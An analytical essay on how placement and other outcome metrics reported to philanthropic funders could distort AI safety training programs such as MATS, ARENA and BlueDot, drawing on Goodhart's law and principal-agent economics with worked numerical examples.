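# How metrics reported to funders can distort AI safety field-building programs

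## AI safety training programs, their funders and the numbers they report

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), test models for dangerous abilities and study how models work inside. Others draft policy or run the field's organizations. The field was still small in early 2024, when MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, estimated that it had about 500 technical researchers.

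Newcomers often enter AI safety through field-building programs, which are courses, fellowships, bootcamps or mentorship schemes meant to bring people into AI safety work or make them better at it. Most programs last a few weeks or months and depend on grants from philanthropic funders. Funders want to know what their grants achieve, so programs report their headcount (how many people they admit or graduate), their placements (participants who move into a job or other position that the program counts as AI safety work) and their placement rate (placements divided by all participants, or by only those who answered a survey). Many also report papers, citations and satisfaction scores.

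Funders are ultimately paying for the work participants do in the years after a program, which no program measures directly. This leaves room for distortion, where a program changes what it does in a way that raises the reported number but lowers, or fails to raise, the value that number is meant to measure. For example, a program might favor applicants who are about to find a job anyway, or shorten its course to fit more people in. It is hard to establish how often this happens because much of the direct evidence consists of programs' own surveys and arguments on web forums.

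### Four programs and their figures

MATS, which long stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a mentored research fellowship. Its summer 2026 round offered 12 weeks of research under an established mentor at a public body, a nonprofit or a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Fellows received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals, and had a research manager to keep the project moving. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, that round had about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers.

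According to the notice inviting applications, MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years, and they had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. About 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded a startup in the field. An earlier MATS notice gave the same 80% figure, but only for alumni who had graduated before 2025.

The longer reports behind these lines are more cautious. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of those, 78% said they were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. The report on the winter 2023–24 round, which had 63 scholars, includes forecasts by mentors. They assessed 56 of the scholars and thought that 77% could produce a first-author paper at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI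 lab, and 16% could found a research organization. The mentors had just spent a winter working with the scholars, so they were well informed but not entirely impartial.

ARENA is a bootcamp in London that teaches engineering skills. Its autumn 2024 course opened with an optional week on the basics of deep learning, followed by a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. Participants built their own projects in the final week. ARENA took 33 people from about 350 applications, three times as many as the previous course. It judged itself by the quality of its participants, the skills they gained, their ties to the AI safety community and how quickly they moved into the field.

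On the last day, the participants rated their enjoyment at 9.1 out of 10 and guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them 10.2 weeks. Four had secured full-time AI safety jobs, and another 24 were applying for such jobs or planning to. Two had become less sure that the field suited them. ARENA also counted this as a benefit, because finding out had taken only a few weeks, but a placement rate does not count it as one.

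BlueDot Impact runs online courses that reach more people, at an earlier stage. MATS told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about the field as someone who had finished BlueDot's alignment course. BlueDot has raised $35 million and advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Laura Thomas-Walters audited what 17 programs publish in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), and found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method behind that figure.

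AI Safety Camp puts volunteers in teams to work on a research project. It began in 2018, is probably the oldest program in the audit, and runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Its most informative figures come from an outside assessment that it commissioned and published in full. Among other things, the assessment covers how many researchers seemed to become much more active in the field after a camp. According to Thomas-Walters, the program has never held a grant from a major funder.

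### What a placement figure leaves open

Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters. A funder who refused all proxies would have very little to go on, because it can take years to learn whether research was valuable, and people in the field disagree about which research is worth anything. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's post, Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, argued that the benefit of AI safety work lies mostly in a lower risk of catastrophe. Nobody can observe that reduction in the near term, he said, and the near-term proxies for it might be highly misleading. He still thought counts of placements, papers and new organizations were useful, though he said it is very hard to tell from them what would have happened without the programs.

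The counterfactual is what would have happened without the program. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, did a MATS fellowship in early 2023. He told Asya Bergal, for the essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Julian Hazell, now a grantmaker in AI governance, credits a career grant and a fellowship with starting his career much faster, but he told Bergal that he would probably have found his way into the work regardless. A placement count would record one placement for each man and would not show this difference.

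A placement's effect on the field also depends on who would otherwise have filled the job. Suppose a fellowship alumnus wins a research post for which an equally good candidate came second. The fellowship reports a placement, but the field has the same number of researchers, of the same quality, as it would have had anyway. According to Thomas-Walters, a placement makes the field grow only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the role. A placement that would not have happened without the program is an added placement. Displacement occurs when the person placed takes a role that an equally good person would have filled, and it can cancel the gain even if the program changed the life of the person placed.

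A program deserves partial credit when it saves time for someone who would have entered the field anyway. MATS's main claim is that it does this. Kidd has defended the emphasis on speeding people up over converting them, arguing that researchers take a long time to train and often need something like an apprenticeship with a mentor, and that mentors are scarce. If that is right, the program may help someone enter the field a year earlier or much better trained. Either would be worth paying for, but a placement percentage doesn't measure either.

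The remaining term, legible, means easy for an outsider such as a funder or employer to see and judge quickly. A job at a well-known laboratory and a conference paper are both legible. It is harder for an outsider to see whether someone has good judgment about which research questions deserve a year of work, though MATS lists this judgment, which it calls "taste", as one of three qualities it tries to develop. In 2023–24, MATS measured progress in taste by scholars' ratings of themselves, which rose by an average of 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. Participants also have reason to care about being legible, because they need work. In the MATS alumni survey, 38% said that the program had given them legible career capital that helped them in hiring rounds. One respondent apologized for giving an answer that was "not very legible", then described feeling much more "in the alignment world" than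 before, knowing more people and hearing of more openings.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, is the most important funder of these programs. Its capacity-building team aims to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes, and now concentrates on AI. Bergal, who works on the team, reports that it gave away over $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's grantmaking capacity for AI. Its largest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the Berkeley research center Constellation and many university groups. ARENA has also thanked Coefficient for its support, and a reader of ARENA's report found a publicly listed grant of £245,895 for the 2024 course. MATS lists other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and several individuals,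 but a program that wants to grow large will eventually approach Coefficient.

The team's reasoning starts from what Bergal calls the multiplier effect argument. A person could spend some time doing AI safety work directly, or could spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do it for a whole career. The second choice nearly doubles the person's lifetime impact. Bergal acknowledges that the argument assumes, among other things, that people can persuade others as talented as themselves. It also assumes that the friend would not have entered the field otherwise. The team has tried to gather its own evidence on this last point instead of relying on what grantees send in.

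In 2020 and again in 2023 it surveyed a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI labs, staff at research and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. One section asked each respondent to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current path. Answers could be anything, and some people named a partner or their own curiosity. In the 2023 table, which covers 329 respondents, 60% had named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and the conferences of the effective altruism movement with 12%. (Effective altruism tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, and a large part of the AI safety field came out of it.)

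Bergal lists several reasons for caution. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through the organizations whose influence it was asking about. Respondents knew who was running the survey, which may have made them think of Coefficient's grantees. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, so they are limited evidence about which programs work now. The team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

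A larger limitation is that nearly everyone in the sample was already in the field or entering it. The survey can show what successful entrants remember as important, but not what fraction of a program's participants entered the field, because it mostly missed people who tried AI safety and returned to other work. The answers also don't show whether respondents would have entered the field without the influences they named. Someone who credits a university group might have found the same ideas in a book six months later.

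Still, the survey results look different from what a placement count would produce. MATS, listed under its earlier name, and BlueDot's online course each scored 2%. MATS scored low partly because it had only started in the winter of 2021–22. But the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of concern about AI risk, scored 11%, more than any training program in the list, and a placement count would leave them out. A funder that took this survey seriously would be less likely to overrate whatever is easiest to count.

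### How far the numbers decide the grants

The clearest case of grants decided by a career metric comes from another Coefficient Giving team, Effective Giving & Careers. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (Coefficient Giving, August 2026) reports that the team's first open call for organizations that help people into high-impact careers drew 474 applications and led to about $13.1 million in grants to 28 organizations. The most common grants went to career-advising and fellowship programs linked to effective altruism in countries such as Sweden, France and Israel. The team says it explicitly evaluated these by how many high-impact career transitions they could bring about per unit of cost.

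The same ratio is easy to calculate for other programs. If the £245,895 grant covered the whole of ARENA's 2024 course, the funder paid roughly £7,450 per participant and £61,500 for each of the four full-time jobs secured by the last day. The second figure depends heavily on when the jobs are counted, because it would fall quickly if even a few of the 24 people still looking found work later.

However, the call is weak evidence about AI safety. A different team ran it with a different budget, and most of its grants had nothing to do with AI. The grants were concentrated most heavily in global health and development, and included fellowships for health economists in Africa and internships at vaccine organizations. By the team's own account, its estimates are early and uncertain, and applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes. The round was also small, at less than a tenth of what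 the capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

That team's own public statements are vaguer. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, its standing call for proposals, explains capacity building partly as "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems". That part of the goal can be counted, but the same sentence also mentions supporting people already in the field and sharing knowledge, and it sets no target for any of them. In a separate call for new AI safety organizations, Coefficient Giving asks promising candidates for their track record, capabilities and vision, and offers $20 million to $200 million or more for scaling up. Notices of grants already made reveal even less. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* gives the amount, $886,285, and the purpose, improving the talent pipeline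 for AI safety, but not enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the decision.

In a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had built up an AI policy advocacy group with philanthropic money argued that AI safety funders judge applications informally and subjectively, with no written scoring criteria. The writer had spent five years reviewing grants for homelessness services, where a published rubric gave a rehousing program up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 8 for supplying the apartments it had promised. Nothing similar seemed to exist in AI safety. Before publishing, the writer sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders and received some corrections, but found that none affected the main point.

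This is testimony from a grantee who was unhappy about never learning what the donors expected, and its explicit claim concerns grants for AI governance, not training programs. It is still some evidence about training programs, because the two share funders. If funders do decide by informal judgment, programs are under less pressure from any single number than critics of metrics tend to fear. A public rubric with points for outcomes would make decisions easier to understand and contest, but every applicant would also learn from it exactly which figures to raise. The grantee did want funders to be free to override the score if they explained why, which would reduce that effect but not remove it.

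Kidd gave a seemingly contradictory account in the same discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit. He wrote that Coefficient has carried out several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them publicly, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He runs a program that benefits from the funder's confidence, and he was guessing about the other grantees. But he is well placed to know about his own program, and the career surveys show that the team does collect evidence for itself. The two accounts can both be true, because a funder can study a program closely and still decide without a fixed formula and without telling applicants what it weighs.

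Eleven people and $150 million a year come to nearly $14 million per staff member, so the team must have limited time to study anything closely. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient's AI teams, describes tens of billions of dollars depending on a tiny number of people able to vet opportunities. This workload suggests that grantmakers would be tempted to rely on summary figures, but nobody has documented one doing so.

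The few cases where both the numbers and the money are visible do not suggest that funders tie grants to the number of placements. MATS wrote in its 2023–24 report that the number of scholars it could take depended on its funding, which was "somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors" in that round. Funders were judging the mentors before any of the scholars had been placed. Rigorous numbers did not bring in the money either. AI Safety Camp published the most thorough assessment of the programs in the audit and has gone without major grants, while BlueDot raised $35 million with a headline figure that outsiders cannot check. Kidd argues that the camp commissioned its assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programs had no strong incentive to do the same.

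Kairos, which runs mentorship programs and supports university groups, is the most recent large example. In 2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient for two years, nearly four times the whole Effective Careers round. In the announcement, Kairos mentions a "shallow retrospective" in which it identified around 80 people who had gone on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. Thomas-Walters describes the $50 million as raised on the basis of that retrospective, but Kairos doesn't make that connection. It thanks Coefficient's capacity-building team for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. This suggests a long working relationship, and the 80 placements may have influenced the grant a great deal or very little.

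So the documented pressure consists of one explicit metric, used by a neighboring team with a fairly small budget, and a stated goal in AI safety that includes more careers. How much placement figures count in decisions about large AI safety grants is not public. Programs may not know either, which could itself create some pressure, because an applicant who has to guess what a funder cares about will probably emphasize the results that are easiest to understand, and has some reason to produce plenty of them.

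## How rewarding a number changes what a program does

Economists and social scientists recognized decades ago that a number tends to become a worse measure once money or policy depends on it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Most people know Goodhart's law through a paraphrase, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", which *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) credits to Keith Hoskins.

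Goodhart warned against inferring from past data that a pattern will continue once someone uses it to steer the system that produced it. Suppose that fellows who found jobs quickly have also tended to do good research. A funder can't assume that this will still be true once programs know that quick placements bring in grants.

Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), which is about public projects meant to improve society. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, the law is that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was meant to track. The law covers two kinds of harm, and either can occur without the other. If a funder relied on placement rates, programs might count placements more generously while teaching exactly as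 before, or count honestly and teach worse.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Each is easy to imagine in a training program, though none of their examples involves one.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from luck alone. If a score is the sum of true quality and random noise, choosing the highest scorers also favors the lucky ones. Suppose twenty bootcamps each train 33 people, and every participant has an even chance of getting a job. Chance alone would spread the bootcamps' placement rates with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the best of the twenty would typically report about 66%. If a funder gave that bootcamp a larger grant, its rate would probably drop back toward 50% with the next cohort, though nobody had done anything wrong. Larger cohorts would reduce this source of noise, but Manheim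 and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scorers.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which people learned to trust it. In Manheim's example, taller people are better at basketball, but very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones. Among programs that place between 30% and 70% of their participants, those with higher rates may well teach better. But a program that places everyone might, for example, train people for a single employer that has already agreed to hire them, and its placement rate would then mostly reflect that agreement.

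Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. Suppose good research attracts hiring managers' attention, which leads to jobs. The placement rate is then some evidence of research quality. If a program starts introducing every participant to hiring managers, more participants may find jobs, but placements will depend less on the quality of their research. Even if the introductions help participants and the program understands what it is doing, the placement rate becomes a worse guide to research quality.

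Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant refer to the possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred them in response. Similarly, if a funder counted how many of a training program's graduates held a research job six months after graduating, the program could create short research posts on its own staff for those who had no other offer. Despite the hostile-sounding name, the people running the program might sincerely want to reduce AI risk and also want to keep their colleagues employed.

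Regressional and extremal effects can appear when a funder merely chooses among programs, but causal and adversarial effects require someone to act differently. Predicting the latter two therefore depends on knowing how much a reward will change what people do.

### Dividing effort between two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills on the test instead. The standard economic model of incentives treated a job as a single task, so it could not represent the opponents' objection. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks that compete for attention, so rewarding one draws effort away from the others.

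Holmström and Milgrom proved that the best contract can be a flat wage, even if the employer can measure some of the work. For example, a homeowner can tell whether a contractor finishes a renovation on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without those qualities, a bonus for punctuality does harm, because the contractor will neglect them to finish on time. The equivalent in field-building would be for a funder who considers depth of research essential, but cannot measure it, to give a grant that does not depend on placements. This gives funders a good reason to rely on informal judgment, though they should still explain their decisions.

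Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works through a simple version with two tasks. A program's effort is a pair of numbers, e = (e₁, e₂), one for each task. The pair f gives the value of a unit of effort on each task, and the pair g gives how much that unit adds to the reported measure. The total value is f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂, and the measure is g·e. If f and g are drawn as arrows, rewarding the measure leads people to do valuable work when the arrows point in nearly the same direction, and is useless when they are at right angles.

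*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk, and applies this framework to research laboratories, nonprofit organizations, and other settings. Risk comes from noise in the measure. Distortion corresponds to the angle between two arrows, one representing how actions affect the measure and the other how they affect the organization's goal. Baker proposed using the cosine of that angle to quantify how well the arrows line up.

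Suppose a program's staff can either help participants find jobs or help them deepen their research. A unit of placement help is worth 1 and a unit of research depth is worth 3, so f = (1, 3). The funder sees only the results of placement help, so g = (1, 0). These weights are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Total effort is the length of the arrow e, so each extra bit of work on the same task is harder than the last. Even the best plan therefore includes some placement help.

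One unit of effort spent entirely on the measure yields a value of 1. The same unit spent in the best direction, with three times as much research depth as placement help, yields √10, or about 3.16. The ratio of the two results, 0.316, is the cosine of the angle between f and g, which is about 72 degrees. The proportional loss is larger after subtracting the cost of the effort. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that if the tasks don't affect each other, the best possible bonus achieves a share of the attainable surplus equal to the square of this cosine, which is 10% in this example.

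### When staff also care about the mission

So far we have assumed that staff care only about the number. This poorly describes people who chose to run an AI safety program, and Holmstrom and Milgrom did not think it described teachers either. They assumed that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking without extra pay for it, and that many people enjoy working up to a point.

Suppose the staff give equal weight to the real value and the measure, so they pursue f + g = (2, 3). Their total effort stays fixed at √10, the length of f. Staff who cared only about real value would spend 1 unit on placement help and 3 on research depth, for a total value of 10. Staff who pursue f + g spend about 1.75 and 2.63 units, for a value of about 9.6. The measure rises by 75%, while the program loses less than 4% of its value. A reward can therefore cause a large jump in a reported figure while doing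 very little harm.

The result depends on how heavily the staff weigh the measure:

| Weight on the measure | Placement help | Research depth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 1.90 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 0.83 | 5.5 |
| Measure only | 3.16 | 0.00 | 3.2 |

The effect on research also depends on whether tasks compete for staff effort. Gibbons points out that his cost function leaves out this potentially important case. If the tasks don't compete and total effort isn't fixed, staff who pursue f + g do 2 units of placement help and still do 3 units of research depth, and the value rises to 11. Under Gibbons's cost function, the burden of the extra work on staff exceeds the value it adds, so somebody is worse off, but the participants' research does not suffer. A program that used new money to hire a careers adviser would be in roughly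 this position.

Distortion is therefore small when staff are strongly motivated by the mission, when the reward for the number is weak, or when effort is not scarce. The public record on large AI safety grants doesn't show funders tying them to placements, which is some reason to think the reward is weak. Funders also don't tell applicants which figures they weigh, and Manheim lists secrecy as one way to limit gaming, though it reduces fairness and transparency.

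The strength of the reward may vary a lot between programs. Gibbons describes contracts that pay a bonus only above some threshold, so the incentive disappears once the worker has passed it. A grant renewal can work the same way. A program well above its funder's expectations has little reason to change its curriculum to increase placements, while one that will close without the grant might give the number of placements a weight closer to 10 than to 1.

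The gradual decline in the table also depends on how the model treats effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study workers whose hours are interchangeable, so an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. With the same values as before, such staff would put every hour into research depth as long as the weight on the measure stayed below 2. Above 2, they would put every hour into placement help, and two-thirds of the value would disappear at once. A funder who had already raised the weight several times without harm might not expect the next increase to cause such a large loss.

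Budde also analyzes a more hopeful case, in which work on one task makes the other easier. With f and g from this example in his illustrative cost function, the achievable share of the surplus rises from 10% to about 48%. Staff rewarded only for placements would then do half a unit of research depth for every unit of placement help, because helping with placements makes the research work easier. This would fit a program where the surest way to get someone hired is to help them do better research. Whether real programs are closer to this case or to the one where staff hours are interchangeable is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a five-week engineering course and a research fellowship.

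Motivation protects a program only if its staff know what is valuable. Manheim describes metrics that fail because the goal is unclear, or because outcomes arrive too late to observe and nobody knows how intermediate results relate to them. AI safety research has both problems. Staff who can't see whether their alumni's work reduces risk may gradually start treating a placement as success in itself. They would care about the mission as much as before, but their idea of it would have shifted toward what is measured, so it would no longer keep them from pursuing placements for their own sake.

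Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, argues that correlation with the desired outcome is the wrong test of a performance measure. A company's earnings and share price both follow the business cycle, so they can be highly correlated, yet a manager paid on earnings may still neglect the long term. Placements and good research could be correlated for a similar reason, since both might increase when AI labs expand, whatever the programs do. A funder could therefore learn little from that correlation about what programs would do if their grants depended on placements.

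### Three routes to a better number

When funders reward a number, a program can change its design, as the multitask model describes, or change only its report. Even if no program changes anything, funders can expand the programs with the best numbers. All three can improve the figures a funder sees, but they do different kinds of damage and leave different evidence.

Rewarding a measured result may do no damage. Gibbons mentions a company that installed car windshields and switched its workers from salaries to payment per windshield. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new terms suited productive workers. But windshields are unusually easy to count. Sears paid its car mechanics from the profits on repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job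 Training to the Poor* (1993) considers a US program whose standards measured the level of trainees' employment and earnings after training, although the program's stated goal was to change them. Those standards might lead training contractors to teach better, or to replace people who were hard to train with people who were easy to place.

To tell whether a program's design changed, an outsider would need to compare its curriculum, admissions criteria and use of staff time before and after a funder began to give weight to the number. Records of why staff made each change would help, since programs revise their courses for many reasons. Even a change made openly to raise placements is a distortion only if the program's value did not rise as well.

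Because people usually hide distorted behavior from researchers, Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, propose a statistical test for it. They estimate how closely a measure tracks an organization's true goal, then check whether that relationship changes when the organization introduces the measure. In data from a public-sector organization, they found evidence consistent with distortion. An equivalent test for AI safety might have independent researchers rate alumni's work several years after a program, without knowing who had found a job quickly. If quick placement predicted good work before funders started looking at it but not afterward, that would be a warning sign. However, the test needs a usable measure of the true goal, and expert ratings would only be another proxy, though probably a better one.

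The simplest way to raise a number is to change only the report, and this can be entirely dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A program might do something milder, such as starting to count part-time contracts as placements or dropping people who didn't answer its survey from the denominator. Participants get the same training as before, but harm comes later if a funder gives money to the program with the most generous definition instead of the one that does the most good.

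An evaluator could apply one definition of a placement to individual participants' records from several years and recalculate the placement rate. The records would need to include people who never found a job in the field, who are the easiest to lose track of. If the published rate rose while the recalculated rate stayed flat, the increase came from how placements were counted. Courty and Marschke's test would not be enough to show this, because a looser definition and a worse curriculum both weaken the link between placements and good research.

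When funders choose which programs grow, the staff's motivation and honesty offer no protection against distortion. The program in the earlier example puts 1 unit of effort into placement help and 3 into research depth, for a value of 10. A second program that does the reverse produces a value of only 6, but its placement measure is three times as high. If a funder has enough money to double one of them and chooses the program with the higher placement measure, the total value rises to 22. Doubling the other would have raised it to 26. This loss can happen even if nobody changes a course or misreports a figure, and everyone at both programs does what they think is best.

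Funders would hold most of the evidence for this route. A researcher would compare the growth of each program's grants with the figures the funder had seen beforehand, and check that the programs' designs and counting rules had stayed the same. Coefficient Giving's Effective Careers round would be a natural place to start, because it explicitly evaluated some applicants by career transitions per unit of cost. The comparison would also need to include programs that the funder turned down. Selecting on a noisy measure weakens its correlation with quality within the selected group, so an analyst who looked only at funded programs might conclude that they had started gaming the number when nothing about them had changed.

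If the funder partly rewarded luck, the expanded programs' placement rates should fall after the grant. Rates might also fall because the programs grew too quickly or because there weren't enough jobs for the additional graduates. Comparing the expanded programs with others that once had equally high rates but did not expand would help separate these explanations. If the other programs' rates fell by the same amount, growth was probably not the cause.

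In practice the routes are likely to overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant say of their four mechanisms. Founders of new programs can see which older programs grew. If those programs had the highest placement figures, some founders will copy their designs and others will copy how they count placements. A funder that meant only to choose among existing programs may therefore influence new ones as well.

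## Placement rates and the choice of candidates who are easy to place

Changing whom a program admits is probably the easiest way to raise its placement rate. ARENA had about ten applicants for every seat in autumn 2024. A program with that many applicants could report better results by giving more seats to people who would have found jobs anyway, without improving its teaching.

Whether that does any harm depends on three quantities. Let p₁ be a candidate's chance of a placement with the program, p₀ the chance of one without it, and d the chance that the candidate's placement displaces someone just as good. A program's expected placement rate is the average p₁ of the people it admits. On average, each admission adds (p₁ − p₀)(1 − d) people to the field. Subtracting p₀ excludes placements that would have happened anyway, and multiplying by 1 − d excludes those that displace someone. Neither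 p₀ nor d affects the placement rate, so a program that wants a higher rate has no reason to consider them.

Suppose a program has ten seats and can fill them all from any one of three groups of applicants. The chances in this table are invented, and for now there is no displacement (d = 0).

| Group | p₁ | p₀ | Placement rate | Added placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% | 1 |
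| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5 |

With group A, the program reports a 90% placement rate but adds only one person to the field, because eight of its nine placements would have happened anyway. With group B, it reports 50% and adds four people. Choosing people merely because they are hard to place would be no better. Ten people from group C, who are hard to place, add only half a placement on average because the program rarely helps them.

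A can still be the right choice if a typical placement from group A is worth more than four times as much as one from group B, perhaps because the people in A are much better researchers. A's single added placement then outweighs B's four, so favoring strong candidates is not in itself a distortion. But the program reports 90% whether a placement from A is worth twice as much as one from B or ten times as much, so a funder can't tell from the rate whether the program chose well.

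Displacement can also reverse the ranking. Suppose people from group B mostly go into junior posts with many good applicants, so that d is 0.8, while people from group A go into specialized posts that employers struggle to fill, so that d is 0.1. Group A then adds 0.9 people to the field and group B only 0.8. Evidence on d is very scarce, because it has to come from employers. Thomas-Walters found none from the programs she audited. The closest was a remark by 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering, which doesn't show whether the employer's next choice would have been worse. The formula also has no term for participants who start organizations and so create posts for other people.

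A program may also help people who would have found a job anyway to find one sooner. Suppose it lets the eight people in group A who would have been placed regardless start work a year earlier, and does the same for the one such person in group B. Over the first two years, group A gives the field ten extra years of work, eight from earlier starts and two from the one added placement. Group B gives it nine, one from the earlier start and eight from the four added placements. Over five years, group B gives 21 extra years of work and group A gives 13. If everyone's work is equally valuable, then speeding up people like those in group A is the better plan only for someone who cares mainly about the next two years or so.

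### What MATS alumni reported

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programs, and its figures show how hard it is to calculate the number of added placements from a placement rate. In its 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni responded. If none of the other alumni were working on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The true share is probably well inside that range, but even p₁, which a program can observe far more easily than p₀, is uncertain.

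The published answers about what would have happened without MATS mostly concern publications, not jobs. The main figure, coincidentally also 78%, is the share who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Thomas-Walters objected that MATS had pooled the two answers. This is a serious problem because "possibly" may mean a one-in-five chance and "probably" four in five. Depending on how the answers divide, MATS could have been responsible for a small minority of these publications or for most of them.

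Relatively few alumni said that MATS had sped up a publication, with 10% saying it did so by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. These figures may understate how well the program achieves its main aim of speeding people up. Alumni who think a paper would never have existed without MATS have little reason to add that it came out sooner, and a person's career can speed up even if their papers don't.

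Since the program, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and gotten past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Only 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress in these hiring rounds. That is a good result for MATS, but a program can help someone get a job they would have gotten anyway, so the answers put no useful limit on p₀.

MATS paid a stipend of $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without one. Thomas-Walters thought this might be the most significant finding. In her view, people motivated enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects people and reporting the result as an effect of the program.

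The argument is plausible, but willingness to work unpaid could also point to the opposite conclusion. People may accept unpaid work because they can't get the same thing elsewhere, and an applicant who expected a good job offer within weeks would have had less reason to spend a summer unpaid. Some may have had savings. MATS responded to what alumni told it by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24.

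A few individual answers are more informative than the percentages. One respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, so this is one of the survey's clearer cases of a placement that the program added. But the same respondent was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

In 2026 Kidd wrote that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. Some later results are in an unsigned analysis of MATS data, which covers a survey of alumni from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents. Asked how MATS had contributed to their outcomes, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analysis includes a caveat that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond. Its summary is also careless, ranking skills below connections and credentials although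 skills come first in the table.

No one can derive p₀ from these answers either. The resumes and references can raise p₁ without making anyone a better researcher.

### Selecting people or speeding them up

Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to help people progress faster and does not expect every hire to depend on the program. That is why it deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them all the resources they need.

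Kidd also had reasons to think p₀ is lower than it looks. MATS pays modestly and carries less prestige than a full-time job at an organization such as Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute, so people who could get such a job immediately would presumably take it. In an earlier comment, he described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who could not find better options. He argued that the realistic alternative to MATS was to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope for a mentor.

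Both points concern what people can do when they apply. An engineer who can't get a safety job in May may well have one by the following May, so p₀ could be low at the end of a fellowship and high a year or two later. We would expect this pattern if MATS mostly helps people get safety jobs sooner. Thomas-Walters replied that the time to a first role is easy to observe, so Kidd's emphasis on speed makes the program's effect easier to test, for instance by comparing fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected.

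The value of this speed depends on how much time AI safety researchers have. Kidd believes that, on a median estimate, AI will reach human-level general ability in only a few years, and that every MATS cohort matters. If time is that short, group A in the ten-seat example is the better choice even if its members are no better than group B's. A funder who expects AI safety to need researchers for the next twenty years should give much more weight to added placements.

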